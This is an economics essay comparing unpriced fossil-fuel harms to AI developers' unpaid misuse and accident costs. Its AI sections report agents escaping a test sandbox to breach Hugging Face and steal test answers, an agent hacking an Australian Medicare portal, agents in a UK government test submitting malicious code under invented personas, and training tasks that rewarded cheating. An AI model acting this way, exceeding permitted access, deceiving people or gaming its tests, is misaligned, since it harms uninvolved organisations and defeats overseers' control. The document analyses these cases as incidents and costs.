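# Unpriced AI misuse and accident risk as an implicit subsidy, and the corrections that energy economics offers

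## When is an unpaid external cost called a subsidy?

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost of an activity that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller and who get no compensation for it. A common example is a firm that pollutes a river with its waste. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of short books on economic thinkers, describes the harm to other people as a less enjoyable riverside park, poorer fishing and extra costs for treating their water. The price of the firm's goods does not include these costs.

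Burning coal, oil and gas imposes very large external costs, and some energy economists call a government's failure to charge for them an implicit subsidy to the fuel. An explicit subsidy is support that lets a product sell below its supply cost, and it usually appears in a government budget. The idea of an implicit subsidy might also apply to developers of artificial intelligence (AI). If a swindler uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, or an AI program malfunctions and damages a stranger's computer system, the victim may well bear the loss. Whether that is a subsidy depends on the definition of the word, which energy researchers have disagreed about for more than twenty years.

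### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

The standard analysis comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou. *The Economics of Welfare* describes a gap between what an activity yields to a firm and what it yields to society. Suppose that a tonne of coal costs $100 to supply and that burning it does $60 of damage to the neighbours. A customer who values the coal at $120 will buy it, although its total cost to society is $160. The remedy named after Pigou, the Pigouvian tax, is a charge equal to the external cost of one more unit of the harmful activity, here $60 per tonne. The tax raises the price to $160, so only people who value the coal at $160 or more will buy it. Economists say that the tax internalises the cost, meaning that whoever causes the cost has to bear it and so takes it into account.

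The neighbours may receive none of the revenue from such a tax. In *How Much Is Energy Subsidized?* (2020), the energy lawyer Robert James writes that he had thought a government would spend the proceeds on correcting the problem, but found that the definition doesn't require this. The tax corrects the problem by raising the price. The government does need to estimate the damage, because a tax of $20 per tonne would leave too much coal burning and a tax of $200 too little.

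Coase (1960) attacked this way of thinking in *The Problem of Social Cost*. Economists who followed Pigou had mostly concluded that the government should make the owner of a smoky factory liable for the damage, tax the smoke, or keep the factory out of residential districts. Coase thought they had missed the problem's "reciprocal nature": sparing the neighbours harms the factory, so the question is which harm is more serious.

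Coase took many of his examples from English court cases. In *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), the noise from a London confectioner's heavy machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next to it. The court ruled for the doctor. Coase argued that the ruling need not decide whether the machines run. If the machines were worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. If the court had ruled for the confectioner, a doctor who cared enough about quiet could have paid him to stop.

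The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas gives the example of a railway whose trains damage a farmer's crop. With one train a day and one field under crops, the railway earns $100 and the farmer $90. A second train would raise the railway's profit to $150 and cut the farmer's to $30, leaving them $10 worse off together. If the law allows the railway to run any number of trains, the farmer can offer it $51 to cancel the second one. The railway then has $151 and the farmer $39, so both gain. If the law instead makes the railway pay for the damage, bargaining still ends with one train and one field, and only the division of the $190 changes. This result, known as the Coase theorem, holds when transaction costs (the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal) are zero.

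A farmer and a railway can bargain with each other, but smoke from a power station harms millions of people a little each. Few of them have reason to pay for negotiations that would mostly benefit others, and if all of them had to consent, any one could hold out for more money. Coase wrote that smoke usually affects so many people that bargaining may cost too much, and that direct regulation might then do better. He added that regulation is costly too, and that the best course is sometimes to leave the harm alone. Most of the damage from fossil fuels is spread across many people in this way, which is why the economists who measure it work with Pigou's tax.

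### The last row of the table

Unpaid external costs came to be called subsidies through attempts to list all the ways in which governments support energy. Neither Pigou's tax nor Coase's bargain requires the term. One such list is Table 1 of *Energy subsidies in the European Union* (Savage, Baruya and Cunningham, 2004), a study for the European Environment Agency (EEA). Five of its six rows are government actions: grants and cheap loans, tax breaks, trade restrictions, public services at less than full cost, and regulation such as price controls. The last row is "Failure to impose external costs", with environmental costs and the costs of insecure supply and volatile prices as examples.

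According to its credit line, the EEA table is adapted from *Reforming Energy Subsidies* (2002), which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) produced with the International Energy Agency (IEA). The EEA probably added the last row, which covers external costs. A copy of what appears to be the earlier table, on GENI's *Policy Options* web page, has no such row and ends with the regulation of the energy sector.

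Savage and colleagues conceded that a failure to impose external costs is "not a subsidy in the traditional sense". They kept it as a category of subsidy because it allows private costs to pass to the public, which subsidises the people who use the energy. They also noted that external costs differ a good deal between energy sources, so accurate prices would help some industries at the expense of others. A coal plant that pays nothing for its smoke has an advantage over a wind farm that produces none, much as it would if the government paid it directly.

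They then left external costs out of their estimate of energy subsidies because nobody could quantify those costs with enough certainty for policymaking. The estimate was about €29 billion for 2001, across the fifteen countries that made up the European Union at the time.

### Two baselines

Measuring a subsidy requires a baseline, a price or cost to compare against. James likens the difficulty to measuring, from shore, the height of someone aboard a boat that rises and falls with the waves. He collected estimates of annual energy subsidies from around 2014 and 2015. International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff estimated fossil fuel subsidies at $5.3 trillion worldwide, while the IEA estimated about $500 billion. The American Petroleum Institute and the British energy department each reported zero for their own country. The figures differ partly because they cover different areas, but much of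 the difference comes from the baseline each body was willing to use.

Trevor Morgan, principal author of UNEP's *Reforming Energy Subsidies* (2008), an update of the 2002 booklet, explained how the answer depends on the baseline price. If the baseline is the market price, coal that sells for what it costs to dig up and deliver carries no subsidy, however many people its smoke makes ill. A government payment to a wind farm for the pollution it avoids does count as a subsidy, although its purpose is to correct a fault in the market. If the baseline includes external costs, coal that sells at its supply cost is selling too cheaply, and a government that allows this could be said to subsidise it.

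Whether an unpaid external cost counts as a subsidy therefore depends on the baseline price. Someone who uses market prices as the baseline will find no subsidy, however large the damage is shown to be. Morgan added that empirical studies often settle for market prices because external costs are extremely difficult to measure.

*Reforming Energy Pricing and Subsidies* (2002), a set of guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), explicitly uses the market baseline. It counts only government actions as subsidies and accepts that this includes support for clean energy. It also recommends that policymakers build external costs into energy prices where they can, through taxes or limits on emissions. This is Pigou's advice, reached without calling the missing charge a subsidy, so the choice of baseline matters less for policy than the dispute over it might suggest.

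### The IMF's formulas and a coal example

The best-known estimates that use the full-cost baseline come from IMF staff, who publish them as their own research and not as the institution's official view. The latest, by Black, Celniak and colleagues (2025), in *Underpriced and Overused*, covers 170 countries. They start from an efficient price, which for fuels that households buy is:

efficient price = (supply cost + environmental cost) × (1 + general consumption tax rate)

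Supply cost means the cost of producing or importing the fuel and delivering it, or what the supplier could have earned by exporting it, whichever is higher. Environmental cost here means the external costs: climate damage, deaths from air pollution and, for road fuels, congestion, accidents and wear on the roads. For fuels that businesses use as an input, the efficient price excludes the consumption tax and equals the supply cost plus the environmental cost.

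The subsidies are the gaps between this price and the actual one. For a business fuel:

explicit subsidy = (supply cost − price) × fuel use, if the price is below the supply cost

implicit subsidy = environmental cost × fuel use, if the price is at or below the supply cost

implicit subsidy = (environmental cost − fuel tax) × fuel use, if a tax lifts the price above the supply cost

For household fuels, both versions of the implicit subsidy are also multiplied by one plus the consumption tax rate. If a country taxes a fuel by more than its environmental cost, the implicit subsidy is zero.

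In India, for example, Black and colleagues put coal's supply cost at less than $3.50 per gigajoule (GJ), which is roughly the heat from burning 40 to 60 kilograms of coal. Carbon damage adds about $8.10 per GJ, at their assumed 2024 value of $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and air pollution adds between $3 and $6. They find that coal prices in most countries roughly match supply costs, so the calculation below uses $3.50 as both the supply cost and the price.

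| Coal in India, 2024 | Dollars per GJ |
|---|---|
| Supply cost, and price | 3.5 |
| Carbon damage | 8.1 |
| Air pollution | 3 to 6 |
| Efficient price | 14.6 to 17.6 |
| Explicit subsidy | 0 |
| Implicit subsidy | 11.1 to 14.1 |

A power station that buys this coal pays between a fifth and a quarter of the efficient price. If India imposed a tax of $5 per GJ, the implicit subsidy would fall to between $6.10 and $9.10. If the government instead forced the price down to $2.50, it would create an explicit subsidy of $1 and leave the implicit subsidy unchanged.

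The air pollution estimate also depends heavily on judgement. India has relatively high emission rates and many people exposed to the pollution, but its estimated damage per GJ is far below the figure of more than $15 for China or the United Kingdom. This is because the researchers put a lower money value on the risk of death in countries with lower incomes, in line with what people there could pay to reduce it. Without that adjustment, the same emissions would imply a much larger implicit subsidy for Indian coal.

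Across all fuels and countries, Black and colleagues estimate explicit subsidies of $725 billion in 2024, or 0.6 percent of world GDP, and implicit subsidies of $6.7 trillion, or 5.8 percent. Air pollution makes up 39 percent of the combined total, climate damage 32 percent, and the external costs of driving 16 percent. Another 4 percent is consumption tax that governments did not collect, which is not an external cost, so the IMF's implicit subsidy includes slightly more than unpaid external costs.

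The second measure makes the most difference for coal, which gets no explicit subsidy in these accounts but makes up 38 percent of the combined total. A government that looked only at its budget would conclude that coal, the dirtiest fuel, covers its own costs.

### The dispute over the word

Critics object that a government that does nothing has not supported anyone. In *Setting the Record Straight on U.S. Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, a brief for a think tank that favours fossil fuels, Tice (2025) describes the IMF's figure as a sum of costs not charged to the industry, and concludes that "it is not a government subsidy, implicit or otherwise". James cites a newspaper columnist who found it "rather Orwellian" to call a failure to tax something a subsidy. Ordinary and legal usage support the critics. The economics dictionaries that James consulted describe subsidies as payments. The World Trade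 Organization's broader definition includes taxes that a government waives, but only if they would otherwise be due, which excludes a carbon tax that was never enacted.

The objection to calling untaxed pollution a subsidy also comes from outside industry. In *Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, a World Bank working paper, Kojima and Koplow (2015) define a subsidy as a deliberate policy action that targets fossil fuels, and add that their definition "concerns government action, not inaction". They wanted to exclude cases such as electricity theft and unpaid bills, which are not policies, but the same rule also excludes untaxed pollution.

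Calling an unpaid external cost a failure to charge assumes that the government ought to have charged for it and that the victims had a right to be free of the harm. Coase's example of the doctor and the confectioner shows that this assumption needs an argument. James similarly objects that the researchers behind an earlier IMF study did not ask whether a country's legislature had considered and rejected a tax on such costs, or whether it might have been entitled to reject one. Black and colleagues answer that environmental costs are as real as supply costs, though more uncertain, and that markets leave them out for lack of property rights, since nobody owns the air and can charge for its use.

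The line between action and inaction is also not always clear. A law that caps what the owner of a nuclear plant must pay after an accident is an action, but it leaves other people with a cost, as inaction can.

Another objection is that the large total is misleading. When IMF staff published their figure of $5.3 trillion in 2015, one headline called it Big Oil's "astronomical hand-out", but oil companies had received no such sum. James thought it would be duller but closer to the truth to say that consumers should be paying some $5 trillion a year more for their energy. Ending the subsidy would also raise less than the full amount, because people buy less of a fuel when it costs more. Black and colleagues expect explicit and implicit subsidies together to reach 7.2 percent of world GDP in 2035 if policies stay as they are, but raising all fuels to their efficient prices by then would bring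 in extra revenue of only 3.3 percent of GDP.

The IMF's implicit subsidy for the United States in 2022, $754 billion, was more than twice the output of the country's oil and gas industry. Tice takes this as evidence that the IMF's numbers are absurd, but it is weaker evidence than he thinks. The IMF figure includes coal and counts damage from both burning fuel and driving, while the output figure covers only oil and gas extraction. An industry can also do more damage than the value it adds, and the damage is measured to find out whether it does.

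The objection to including traffic costs is stronger, because congestion and accidents depend on how much people drive, and an electric car causes as much congestion as a petrol car. Black and colleagues accept that congestion charges and similar tools would address these costs more efficiently, and they reduce the amounts to allow for drivers who respond to expensive fuel by buying a more economical car. The reduced amounts still make up more than $1 trillion of the 2024 total. Adding up external costs requires deciding which product each cost belongs to, and assigning traffic costs to fuel is debatable.

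Doug Koplow, Masami Kojima's co-author, holds a middle position. Writing on the Earth Track blog about the $5.3 trillion estimate, he separated subsidies that come from government action from external costs, which "result from government inaction". He considered both important and welcomed the IMF's efforts to value the damage in money, but he doubted that combining the two was good tactics. He wrote that it might not make reform easier, since removing even the smaller amount would strongly help cleaner energy, while trying to remove the larger one could end in political gridlock or riots.

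The IMF's projections give some reason to consider both explicit and implicit subsidies. Ending explicit subsidies everywhere would cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by 6 percent and prevent 70,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Charging for the external costs as well would cut emissions by 46 percent and prevent 1.1 million deaths. Koplow may be right that governments can manage only the first reform, but most of the projected benefit comes from the second. Ending an explicit subsidy saves the money a government spent on it, while ending an implicit one requires the government to estimate the damage, find something to tax and defend a new charge to voters.

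Black and colleagues say they use "implicit subsidy" for convenience, and that readers who prefer other terms could speak of "underpriced environmental (or external) costs". James reached a similar view. He first thought that the IMF had abused the language, but then asked what anyone gains from arguing about it.

### What the label adds

The claim that Indian coal sells for $11 to $14 per GJ less than its full cost to society is enough to support Pigou's case for a tax, whether or not the gap is called a subsidy. Calling it a subsidy can be useful because it invites comparison with deliberate government spending. For comparison, Black and colleagues cite worldwide support for installing clean technology, which came to around $70 billion in 2023. The $6.7 trillion in uncharged damage is about a hundred times as large, which suggests that this support is working against a much larger implicit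 subsidy.

Anyone who calls an unpaid external cost a subsidy also holds the government responsible for leaving that cost with the people it fell on. That is a judgement about who should have paid, which no formula can settle. The comparison also needs a damage estimate that people accept. In 2004, Savage and colleagues had the category but no figure for it, so their readers could learn little from the word "subsidy" except that somebody was not paying.

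## Which harms from AI do developers leave others to pay for?

Harm from AI varies much more than the carbon dioxide from a tonne of coal, which is about the same wherever someone burns it, so it helps to sort the harms before asking who pays for them. Misuse harm is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system, such as fraud. Accident harm comes from a system acting in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. Systemic harm arises from many systems or uses together, and nobody can trace it to one of them. An example is the extra money a hospital spends on computer security because attackers in general have better tools. This section leaves out pollution from the electricity that data centres use, which is an ordinary energy externality.

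It also matters whether the person harmed is a customer. If an AI coding assistant deletes a company's files, the company can switch to another supplier, ask for its money back or insist on better terms next year. If such accidents are common, the developer will have to charge less. The price then covers part of the harm, though it may not cover all of it, because customers can misjudge the risk or sign contracts that limit what they can claim. But a stranger whose server the same assistant breaks into has no contract with the developer and no business to withdraw. Only the stranger's loss is an external cost, and strangers bore most of the losses described below.

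### Accidents during testing

The best-documented accidents of 2026 happened while companies and a government body were testing models. Testers measure how well a model can break into computers, partly to learn what a malicious user could do with it. For these tests, they often switch off the filters that block such work in public products. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an article on the security news site The Record.

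The largest known case affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents found a way out, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to the test. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the incident involved about 1,200 agents over seven days.

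Hugging Face did most of the cleanup. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Staff worked around the clock to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. They brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police before they knew whose agents were responsible. They also advised users to replace their own access keys and check their accounts, which left a little of the work to people who had even less to do with OpenAI's test.

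One of the costs came from other developers' safety measures. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Its staff had to run a freely downloadable model on their own computers to review more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did not present this as an argument against filters, but it shows that a precaution against misuse can also cost somebody money.

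Other companies had smaller costs. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. One of OpenAI's software suppliers had to repair a flaw that the agents had exploited, although a criminal might have found it later.

OpenAI had costs of its own. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity". It shut down the unreleased research model that had taken part. It also helped Hugging Face investigate and brought it into a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's account mentions no payment to Hugging Face, and neither company put a figure on its costs when it described the incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies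 say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The same article raised the question of liability. That question is still open, and California has sued OpenAI over the attack.

Coase's solution, bargaining between the parties, could not have helped here. His doctor and confectioner lived next door and could see what they were bargaining about. Hugging Face had no way of knowing that it should pay OpenAI to seal its test environment better, and OpenAI did not know that Hugging Face was at risk.

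### Three months before the victim knew

An earlier accident took longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, some of it non-public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI notified the agency that runs Medicare by emailing its inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later.

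Nobody has shown that patients lost anything. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar assurance in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), but cautioned that this was the belief "at this stage". The cost fell on the public budget. Security staff spent days confirming and repairing the flaw, and some analysts worked overnight. The government then set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms.

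The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI would set up an Australian task force and support government work with credits from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services. This is partial compensation, but it is hard to value. If the credits pay for OpenAI's own services, they probably cost the company less than their face value, and the government might not have chosen to buy those services with cash. At the end of September, the government had still not determined who was legally responsible.

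The delay matters because a victim can't ask anyone to pay for harm it doesn't know about. For the 83 days between the break-in and the email, a damaged party in Australia did not know it had been harmed. The flaw was still there when staff checked on 15 September, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it. Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI went back through its records and reported what it found. A victim of a less thorough or less candid developer might never have known whom to ask for money.

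### A test run by a government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer rejected the code.

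AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the burden was mainly the work of checking and cleaning up. Its staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and then reviewed every run. They and GitHub, which hosted the software project, removed what the agent had left behind and contacted the users it had approached. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that AISI scanned about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behaviour. British taxpayers paid for AISI's share of this work, and GitHub and the maintainer spent their own time on the rest.

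It would be unfair to hold the developers responsible for all of this. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters, and it admitted that errors in the set-up made some of the tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. But it also found that agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and its models' willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. It gives this explanation for this incident and for three break-ins by Anthropic's own models, which the company had disclosed on 30 July. If the harm had been large, AISI and Anthropic would have had grounds to dispute how much of it each should pay for.

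All three accidents happened while the developer, or someone working with it, was preparing or testing models, not while a customer was using a product. The more capable of the OpenAI models at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. In energy terms, the accidents resemble a spill at the mine more than smoke from the power station. Their known costs were modest, mostly skilled people's working hours, and are no guide to the cost of the catastrophes that some researchers fear.

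### Misuse, and what would have happened anyway

Evidence on misuse comes mainly from agencies that watch for attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, which had hit organisations in several sectors. In late September, The Record reported that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in software repairs, and its coverage of the NCSC's annual report on 3 November included a similar reservation. The trend is therefore only a few months old, and some of the rise may come from defenders looking harder.

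When an attack succeeds, the organisation attacked usually bears the first losses, since it has to restore its systems and may lose business while they are down. Its customers are harmed if their data leaks, and its insurer pays if the policy covers the attack. The attacker ought to pay for the damage, but the victim has to find him first. The developer of the AI model he used normally pays nothing towards these losses, though it may lose a customer if it closes his account.

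Often the attacker has no account that the developer could close. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine, so its developer earns no fee from an attacker and cannot cut off their access. An illegal reseller sells access to a commercial model without the developer's permission, which lets the attacker get around the developer's rules against misuse.

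Bans on misuse catch some people, but Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out this limit in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, its summary of a year of Anthropic's reports on attackers. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models or another company's to avoid being watched. Even so, the cases Anthropic saw included a state-sponsored group that had turned Anthropic's coding tool into a platform for automated attacks.

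The loss from an AI-assisted attack should count as a cost of AI only to the extent that AI added to it. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools did change the speed, scale and cost of their work. Suppose that a gang would have broken into ten firms last year without AI and broke into fifteen with it. The harm due to AI is then the loss at the five extra firms, plus any additional damage at the other ten. The victims can document all fifteen losses, but nobody can observe what the gang would have done without AI.

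Fraud losses are also hard to attribute to AI. A pensioner who loses money to a swindler using a chatbot might have lost it to a convincing letter twenty years ago. Even a careful national total of fraud losses would include many swindles that needed no AI and others in which AI played only a minor part, such as correcting the spelling. Developers have taken some voluntary steps against fraud. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2025), an industry body, announced that OpenAI had joined as a foundation member to help combat AI-enabled fraud. Such work may prevent some losses, but it does not compensate people who have already been cheated.

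### The cost of being ready

Many organisations that no AI agent has attacked are also paying. An Australian government advisory under the Protective Security Policy Framework describes a "vulnerability storm" in which advanced AI makes known flaws and ageing systems more dangerous. The NCSC took a similar view in December, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Each organisation has to decide how to respond and pay for the work from its own budget.

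Some of the cost is lost service. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, guidance from the country's cyber security agency, advises boards to accept occasional brief outages of websites and other online services, because staff will have to install security patches more often and a hurried patch can itself go wrong. A shop that closes its website for an hour to install a patch loses an hour's sales. It can't bill any one developer for the loss, since the threat comes from all capable models together, including some that do not exist yet.

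It is doubtful, however, that AI developers should answer for all of this. The companies that sold faulty software had a part in it, and so did the organisations that put off replacing it. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to long-standing weaknesses. When a firm now replaces a system it should have replaced in 2015, part of what it spends is an expense it had put off. Coase's point about reciprocal harm applies here, because the loss requires both a capable attacker and a weakness to exploit, and fixing the weakness may be the cheaper remedy.

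Government budgets don't help much in separating the costs of AI from other security costs. Britain announced a £90 million package for cyber security in 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). But the package covered cyber security in general, and the National Cyber Security Centre traced most of the serious incidents to hostile states. Some of the £90 million is surely a response to AI, but there is no breakdown of how much.

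### What developers already spend or lose

Developers also bear some costs voluntarily, some of them considerable. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features until teams met set targets. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for roughly a month because some tasks rewarded models for cheating, and it pulled more than a tenth of the tasks for repair. These steps came before the July disclosures. Afterwards, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and suspended the riskier parts of their training for several weeks.

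Anthropic also limits whom it sells to. It offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, through Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme announced in April 2026. The general public gets a sibling model, Fable 5, with filters built in. Anthropic presumably gives up some revenue by keeping a very capable model from most of its customers. The restriction makes misuse harder, but it did not prevent the AISI incident, because AISI was a trusted tester with permission to run Mythos 5 unfiltered.

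Anthropic's spending on precautions is like fitting a power station with a scrubber, which removes sulphur from its smoke. The scrubber reduces the damage the station does, so estimates of the station's external cost should be lower, but the neighbours still bear the damage from the smoke that gets through. Similarly, Anthropic's precautions reduce the expected harm to others but don't compensate them for the harm that still occurs. Some of the spending also protects Anthropic itself, because the same security work guards its models against theft.

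A developer's own losses from an accident give it a reason to be careful, but too weak a reason when others are also harmed. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $5 million and delays the developer's research at a cost of $2 million. Preventing it would be worth up to $7 million, but the developer will spend at most $2 million because the victim bears the rest of the loss.

If a developer's reputation suffers and customers leave for a rival, the rival gains what the developer loses. The loss therefore affects the developer much as a fine would, but society doesn't lose an equal amount. Losing $5 million of profit this way would give the developer as much reason to be careful as paying the victim $5 million. The victim would still be uncompensated, as a polluter's neighbours would be under a Pigouvian tax if the government kept the revenue.

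OpenAI clearly thought its reputation was at stake. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian MPs in October and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The political consequences may cost more. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", which would also affect developers that had nothing to do with the breach.

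None of this shows how much business OpenAI lost, if any. Reputational damage is also a poor substitute for making developers pay for the harm they cause, because customers can react only to what they hear about. The Medicare breach became public after OpenAI had found and reported it, so a developer that expects to lose customers over such news has a reason not to search its records thoroughly. Outside investigators can weaken that incentive. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement was voluntary and initially ran for eight weeks.

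### Flaws found and repaired

The same abilities that help attackers also help people who repair software. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand repairs in a month. He credited AI with enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits, including people who have never paid an AI company. Economists would call this an external benefit, and any tally of AI's effects on strangers should include it.

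However, a benefit to one third party does not cover another's costs. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines whether or not a bank had safer software. The repairs also reach people unevenly, because each organisation has to install them. Those that are slow to do so may be worse off than before if attackers study the repair to find the flaw. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers could, for the time being, use AI more freely than defenders. He expected attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

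## Does the subsidy category fit AI developers?

The IMF staff method for calculating coal's implicit subsidy works for AI only if the harm falls on outsiders, developers pay less than its full cost, and it grows with some measure of output. Applying the method is also more doubtful for AI than for coal because a criminal may have chosen to do the harm, and because AI may benefit outsiders as well as harm them.

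### Developers would share in a catastrophe

The cost of rebuilding Hugging Face's machines was clearly external to OpenAI. A catastrophe is harder to classify, because the developer's own people would be among the victims. A coal company's directors can live upwind of the power station, but nobody could move away from a disaster that killed everyone. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website on the dangers of superintelligent AI, states the objection: "If everyone dies, they die too." Developers might therefore seem to have every reason to avoid the disaster already.

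However, they would bear very little of its cost. One person's life is one of about 8 billion at stake. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, uses the standard American figure of $10 million for the value of a life, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000. If skipping a safety test adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, then at Jones's figure, avoiding the added risk to the chief executive's own life is worth $1,000.

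If she valued her life a thousand times more highly, her own risk would come to $1 million. Her company is worth $1 trillion, so its expected loss is another $100 million. Everyone else's risk comes to about $800 billion, even if each life is valued at a tenth of the American figure. She would weigh $101 million, or about one part in 8,000 of the total, and the company would skip the test if doing so saved it $200 million.

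Counting losses to future generations would make the company's share smaller still. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages.

The arithmetic is less convincing for large risks. Economists derive the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small dangers, and few executives would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for $1 million. A reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an online essay by an economist, asked why a chief executive who valued survival and thought the danger was near would keep investing in more capable models. The essay had explained that an employee might carry on because they expect the company to replace them if they quit. A chief executive can similarly expect a rival company to carry on if theirs stops.

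Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models that reasoning as a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do. Each player expects the other to deploy if it waits. A catastrophe would ruin both players whoever caused it, so each expects the same loss whether it deploys or waits, and only the prize for being first affects its choice. Even a player that counts its own ruin deploys too early, because it ignores the equal loss to the other player. The result depends on the race already being under way and the winner taking nearly everything. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players who have not yet started racing can cooperate if the danger exceeds the prize.

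Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies racing through a late stage of AI development. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and none counts losses to outsiders. In an illustrative scenario, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If the three chose a common speed, still considering only their own interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

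The uncounted danger explains only part of that gap. Gan also calculates a risk of 33 percent if each company counts the whole danger it creates for all three but still competes for commercial leadership. The catastrophe is an external cost, but removing an implicit subsidy would not by itself end the race, because a developer that fully counted the danger would still have a reason to hurry to win customers before its rivals do.

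### Developers already pay something

A developer whose carelessness harms a stranger may have to pay for it. According to *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema magazine essay that argues for tougher rules, American developers are liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. A developer that took all the usual precautions owes nothing for harm that still occurs. New technology also has few well-established precautions, which makes it harder to show that a developer skipped one.

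IMF staff subtract fuel tax from the external cost of fuel. The AI equivalent of that tax is whatever developers pay to victims or the government because of the harm. If ten accidents cost strangers $5 million each and only one victim recovers their full loss, the developer has paid $5 million of the $50 million total, leaving $45 million uncharged.

California, New York and Illinois have added duties and fines. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation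 and $3 million for later ones.

A fine of $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. It depends on whether the company broke a rule, not on how much damage its model did. New York's approach is like fining power stations that fail to report their smoke while letting those that report it correctly emit it for free. The duties may still reduce harm, as a requirement to fit scrubbers would, and complying with them costs money.

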